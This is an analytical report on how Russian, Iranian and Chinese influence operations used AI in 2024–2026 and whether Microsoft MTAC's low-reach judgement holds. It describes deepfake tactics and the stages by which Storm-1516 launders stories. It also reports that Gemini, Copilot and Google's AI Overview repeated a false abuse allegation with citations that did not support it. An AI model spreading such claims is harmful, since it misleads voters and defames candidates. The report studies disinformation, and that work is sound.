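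In *Cheap Tricks*, a study for the research company Graphika, Sadek and Fulde-Hardy (2025) examined nine operations and concluded that AI had increased their speed and scale but not their quality. Engagement figures showed little organic reach. One of the nine, the Russia-linked CopyCop, set up more than 200 websites in 2025. It uses language models to plagiarise, translate and edit articles from mainstream outlets, much as Storm-2035 did, and its operators sometimes left their prompts in the published text. Researchers had already caught all nine operations, so the sample may overrepresent careless ones. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy describe engagement with CopyCop's posts as minimal, but note that VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, credited the operation with very high visibility.

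### Storm-1679 after 2024

Storm-1679 is the best-documented example of growing output. According to Recorded Future (2024), outside researchers gave it two other names in separate investigations. Agence France-Presse and the research collective Antibot4Navalny described it as "Matryoshka" in January 2024. That June, the Finnish software company CheckFirst named it "Operation Overload" and identified more than 800 research and media organisations the operation had targeted.

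WIRED's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the operation produced 230 separate pieces of content between July 2023 and June 2024, about 19 a month. Between September 2024 and May 2025, the period CheckFirst and Reset Tech studied, it produced 587, about 65 a month. The number of videos rose from 150 in the 14 months to July 2024 to 367 in the nine months from September, and most of the newer ones used AI, according to WIRED. Some of the increase may come from watching more platforms, but the researchers attribute much of it to cheap or free consumer AI tools, which let the operators quickly make several versions of the same story.

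The researchers could identify only one of the tools, Flux AI, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs. WIRED reports that they ran some of the operation's pictures, including fake scenes of Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris, through detection software, which gave a 99 per cent likelihood that Flux had made them. Black Forest Labs told the magazine that preventing misuse would take cooperation between developers, platforms and authorities.

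Much of this output went directly to journalists and fact-checkers. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload* counts more than 700 emails to them since September 2024, and nearly 600 fakes that misused the identities of over 180 people and institutions. If one aim is to waste fact-checkers' time, sending many fakes is useful even when the public ignores them, and engagement figures do not measure that effect.

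The operators also seem to have put speed ahead of careful work. In early 2025 they used AI to clone experts' voices, according to *Stolen voices*, by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies extremism and disinformation. By the second quarter, fakes that impersonated individuals such as journalists and academics had fallen by 30 percentage points to 7 per cent of posts on X, while those that impersonated media organisations had risen from 50 to 70 per cent. According to ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* (2025), the operators probably made this change to produce content faster and more simply. AI voiceovers remained so common that ISD's analysts used them as one of the signs of the operation.

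ISD found no notable engagement from real users. X removed 73 per cent of the posts in ISD's sample, up from 20 per cent in the previous quarter, and TikTok and Bluesky removed more than 90 per cent. Bots seemed to account for most or all of the activity on X and TikTok. One network of bots made all its reposts within the same minute, and some TikTok accounts had more likes than views. WIRED reports that videos from 13 of the operation's TikTok accounts had 3 million views, but some of those views may not have come from people.

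The same problem arose in 2026. Before Sweden's parliamentary election, Alliance4Europe's *Illegal Russian influence operation continues to go unimpeded on X* described how one set of accounts posted the fakes while another supplied likes, reposts and views. In September, Antibot4Navalny found 16 videos in which American celebrities seemed to urge people not to vote for Democrats in the midterm elections. All of them displayed CNN's logo, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Lautman (2026), in *Russia Shifts Its Matryoshka Network Toward the U.S. Midterms*, adds that the operators had combined real footage with manipulated audio. The group could now write the celebrities' words itself instead of tricking celebrities into recording messages, as it had needed to do in 2023.

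Scores more clips with false allegations against Democratic candidates followed, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for* (2026) summarises Bloomberg's finding that some posts reached 200,000 views within an hour and then stopped gaining views, with almost no likes or reposts. MTAC reported in September 2024 that a Storm-1679 video about Kamala Harris had passed 100,000 views on X in four hours, but it did not say how many of the viewers were real, and Bloomberg's findings cast some doubt on that figure.

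Real users sometimes spread the operation's content. Lautman writes that during a German election in September 2026, it aimed English-language fakes at pro-Trump accounts in the United States. She says some of these users shared the fakes with large followings, often without knowing they came from Russia, but she does not say how many people saw them.

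## How MTAC judged reach and effectiveness, and whether the judgement holds

### The argument of April 2024

MTAC explained its reasoning about AI in its election report of April 17, 2024. Its analysts had logged incidents of states using generative AI, and found that Russia, Iran and China had all done so since the previous summer. Little of the content had reached many people on social media, and MTAC had seen it deceive people in only a few cases. The disinformation that audiences shared was mostly simple forgeries of a kind propagandists had used for a decade. For example, fake news stories under a real outlet's logo drew several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the team had assessed. Microsoft concluded that the hypothesis of mass deception by polished deepfake videos had "not borne out".

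This conclusion covers only high-production synthetic video and rests on the evidence available by April 2024. MTAC expected the simplest manipulations to have the most impact in the November election, but warned that if someone launched a sophisticated deepfake against it, the tool to make it was probably not on the market yet.

In April, MTAC compared fake news stories with fully synthetic videos. In October, Microsoft wrote that rudimentary techniques also had much more impact and reach than AI-enhanced content. This broader claim is harder to defend, because MTAC had singled out AI-enhanced material in April as the kind more likely to work.

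### Five conditions for a successful AI fake

The April report also listed the conditions under which MTAC thought AI content had a better chance:

- The maker alters real material instead of generating everything. Viewers often see through a video of Putin or Zelensky in which almost everything is fabricated. A little synthetic audio over real footage is more convincing, and also cheaper.
- The fake is audio, not video. Recordings to train a voice model on are available for more people, the work takes less computing power, and listeners have no odd-looking hands or lips to warn them.
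- People encounter it in private. Crowds on social media are good at spotting fakes, but someone on the phone or reading a direct message has nobody else's opinion to go by.
- It arrives during a crisis or breaking news, when people are frightened and the facts are still unclear.
- It shows someone the audience doesn't know well. American voters had seen hundreds or thousands of videos of the presidential candidates, but few would know how a local election worker talks.

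MTAC's example for audio is a recording that seemed to be of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka and the journalist Monika Tódová. Microsoft places it in the Slovak "presidential election cycle", but it appeared shortly before the parliamentary election of September 30, 2023. The mistake may have arisen because Slovakia elected a president in the spring of 2024, just before MTAC published its report. Microsoft does not say who made the recording, link it to a state or estimate how many people believed it, so the example illustrates what a cloned voice might do in an election without showing that a state had succeeded with one.

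MTAC supports the other conditions more with reasoning than with cases. For crises, it cites the Chinese pictures of the Maui wildfires, for which it had no audience figure. For private settings, it names no case. The lack of private cases matters because MTAC's finding of low reach concerns social media. If AI fakes work best in phone calls and private messages, its analysts mostly studied a setting where the fakes are less effective.

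### A cloned voice and a staged accident

In mid-September 2024, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a video in which an artificial voice made Harris appear to mock the attempts on Trump's life. After an RT correspondent shared it on September 23, its views on X reached the tens of thousands, according to Microsoft.

A few weeks earlier, Storm-1516 had released a video in which an actor claimed that Harris had paralysed a girl in a hit-and-run accident in 2011. Microsoft reported that the video received millions of impressions (appearances on someone's screen). Stars and Stripes (2024) reported 7 million views on X alone. Even if the deepfake's "tens of thousands" of views meant 99,000, the staged video had about 70 times as many.

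In April, Microsoft described the stages in which Storm-1516 usually spreads a story. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist first makes the claim in a video, on a channel created for the purpose. Seemingly unrelated websites then cover it as news, some based in the Middle East and Africa and others English-language outlets such as DC Weekly. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers pass the story on, and after days or weeks Americans repost it, probably unaware of its origin.

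For the accident story, the group used a website that posed as a San Francisco news outlet and that Microsoft found was only days old. X accounts with as many as half a million followers shared the video, according to Stars and Stripes, and the website soon vanished. MTAC thought most of Storm-1516's videos were obviously scripted, but that the group was good at building a superficial body of evidence around a sensational claim. The same preparation could have helped a video with a computer-generated witness.

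The group's other videos complicate the comparison.

| Video | Technique | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| Harris on the attempts on Trump's life | Real footage with an AI voice | Tens of thousands of views on X |
| Attack on a supposed Trump rally attendee | Staged | Millions of views |
| Hit-and-run accident | Staged, with an actor | 7 million views on X |
| Rhinoceros in Zambia | Staged, with an actor | No figure |
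| Accusation against Walz | Disputed | Nearly 5 million views on X in under 24 hours |

In the post that introduced the October report, Microsoft (2024) mentioned the Harris deepfake, the rhinoceros video and the Walz video, and said that most of these videos had received minimal engagement. The Walz video clearly received more, so the rhinoceros video seems to have done poorly too, even though Storm-1516 staged it in its usual way and an RT correspondent promoted it. Simple forgeries also fail, and comparing the biggest staged successes with one unsuccessful deepfake may exaggerate the difference.

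The Walz video is the hardest case for MTAC's judgement, because researchers were unsure how its makers had manipulated it. If a real actor read a script, the video is another successful staged forgery, but if AI generated the speaker's face or voice, then an AI fake had at least 50 times the views of the Harris deepfake and the October comparison no longer holds. Microsoft drew its general conclusion about AI and simple techniques in the same report, without establishing whether the video used AI.

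### What MTAC could and could not measure

MTAC could log AI content only when its analysts recognised it. They would probably have noticed a mass deception on public platforms, because a fake seen by millions attracts fact-checkers. But unrecognised AI use could still have skewed MTAC's ranking of techniques, since even the Walz video, which drew millions of views and plenty of scrutiny, left no clear answer about whether it used AI.

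Text is even harder to recognise. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives from placing almost 100 invented news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes Darren Linvill, a Clemson University researcher, who said the stories read as authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish them. OpenAI had an advantage because the operatives used ChatGPT. An analyst who saw only the published articles would have had much less evidence.

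View counts have a different weakness in that they do not measure belief. Low reach is good evidence against mass deception, because a fake that few people see cannot deceive many, but high reach is much weaker evidence of success. The accident video had 7 million views, but some viewers will have laughed at it, and others will have watched it more than once. MTAC's figures support the claim that simple forgeries had more reach, but not its claim that they had more impact.

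Deception may also be the wrong test for some content. In *Generative Propaganda Explained*, Vickie Wang describes a study written with Microsoft researchers and others, who did fieldwork in Taiwan during the 2024 election. They use "generative propaganda" to mean AI content that shapes what feels important online, whether or not it fools anyone. Volga Flood's zombie video would fit this definition.

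The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of technique from that of distribution. Storm-1516 had a network of websites and a practised routine, while Microsoft attributed the Harris deepfake only to unnamed "Russian influence actors". A fair test would have the same group release staged and AI-generated videos through the same channels. In MTAC's defence, it was describing what voters saw, and a group with good distribution chose to stage its videos. But that choice could reflect habit or the quality of the tools in 2024, and neither would be a lasting reason to expect AI fakes to fail.

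Because MTAC published neither its log nor its full method, outsiders cannot recalculate "several times more views". Other researchers independently found low reach. Google saw almost no real engagement with Storm-1376's videos before Taiwan's election, and OpenAI saw little engagement with Storm-2035's posts. Lesser (2024), in *Foreign Malign Election Meddling Persists but Struggles to Gain Traction*, a memo for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, found that many Russian, Chinese and Iranian operations had failed to gain significant traction, and urged the US government to publish estimates of reach whenever it exposes an operation. These findings strengthen MTAC's claim that AI content rarely reached many people. They also suggest a more ordinary reason, which is that most foreign propaganda reached few people whether or not it used AI.

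According to Microsoft, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) confirmed in September 2024 that Russia was using both AI-generated content and traditional techniques, and that the accident video was staged. This supports MTAC's attribution and its classification of that important video. Microsoft cites no audience figures from ODNI, so the assessment does not confirm the comparison of reach.

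### DC Weekly before and after AI

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, examined how AI changed the output of DC Weekly, one of the outlets MTAC had linked to Storm-1516. BBC journalists and Clemson researchers had exposed the site in December 2023 as part of a Russian-backed network.

ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* reports that the researchers compared nearly 23,000 articles from before and after the operators adopted AI. Daily output more than doubled, and the articles remained as persuasive as before. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* adds that the site relied on a narrow range of hyperpartisan sources before adopting AI and drew on many more outlets and topics afterwards. Some articles still contained prompts for the model to rewrite stories with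 a particular slant, such as criticism of US support for Ukraine.

The rise in output was unlikely to be a coincidence, according to statistical models. But the study covered only one site, so it is hard to rule out that the operators also changed something else at the time, such as their budget. The main results cover how much the site published and how persuasive its articles were, not how many people read them, so they are compatible with MTAC's finding of low reach. But they show a benefit that MTAC would miss by comparing individual items.

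DC Weekly also makes it hard to separate AI fakes from simple forgeries. Storm-1516's staged stories ran on a site that used AI to help produce other articles, and those articles made it look more like a working news outlet. AI may also have helped fill the site that carried the accident video. Lesser attributes a website for Californians that carried such a video to CopyCop, the network that rewrites news with language models, but Microsoft does not say whether AI wrote anything on the San Francisco site. If it did, AI contributed to what MTAC presents as its best example of success without AI.

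### Microsoft's later counts

Citing Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, the Bangladeshi news agency UNB reports that the company detected more than 200 instances of AI-generated content from foreign adversaries in July 2025, over ten times as many as in 2023. UNB describes this as more than double the 2024 figure, whereas Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft: Sharp Increase in AI-Aided Cyberattacks From Russia, China*, gives more than four times the number in July 2024. Because the count covers samples that Microsoft had assessed, it would also rise if analysts looked at more material or became better at recognising AI.

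In the same report, Microsoft scores AI content by its potential stakes, its reach and how long it persists across platforms, and charts average impact against average sophistication for China, Iran and Russia. The chart comes with no explanation of how analysts weight the three factors. Microsoft also describes new "AI-first" actors moving "from spectacle to saturation", flooding platforms with synthetic media to numb audiences and exhaust detection systems. Views per item are a poor measure of whether that strategy works, because no single item has to draw a large audience.

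The next edition (Microsoft, 2026) covers July 2025 to June 2026. Its contents list has a section on nation-state and geopolitical threats but none named for influence operations.

In *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (October 2026), DiResta accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but treats their influence on public opinion as an open question. Her opening examples include Iranian state propagandists who used Anthropic's model Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns. View counts would not measure that use of AI, because audiences would not see it.

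### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The research company Graphika and others linked the video to Storm-1516.

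The evidence for AI was better here than in the Walz case. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people to malign Senate* (2026) reports that Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, judged that AI had probably generated the video. Farid thought AI was probably also used in a video against Sherrod Brown, a Democratic candidate in Ohio, but called that one a "fairly low-tech fake". Linvill connected both videos to Storm-1516 because the accounts sharing them had shared the group's earlier material.

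The Talarico video is closer to the fair test that was missing in 2024, because the same group made the same kind of accusation and apparently replaced its actor with AI. It had less than a fifth of the Walz video's first-day views. But Talarico was running in one state while Walz was on a national ticket, and X limited the video's spread by suspending the account. Inflated view counts, like those Bloomberg found for Storm-1679 that autumn, could distort either figure. The case still shows that an AI fake can reach a large audience when an experienced group distributes it. It also fits MTAC's condition about little-known people, because few viewers could know how the supposed student looked or sounded.

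The claim then spread through chatbots and AI search results, a route that MTAC had not considered in April 2024. Almost a day after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's own Copilot repeated the false claim, and so did the AI Overview in Google's search results, with citations that did not mention the matter. In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former director of ODNI's Foreign Malign Influence Center, attributes this to a "data void", in which the false story was already online but reliable reporting about it was not. Brandt says it is unclear whether Storm-1516 was targeting chatbots.

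Brandt argues that a chatbot's answer carries more authority than a post and can reach a much broader audience than a meme. The first claim is plausible, but checking the second would require knowing how many voters asked about Talarico in those hours and what answers they got. Google and Microsoft are best placed to find out, but neither responded to NewsGuard's request for comment.
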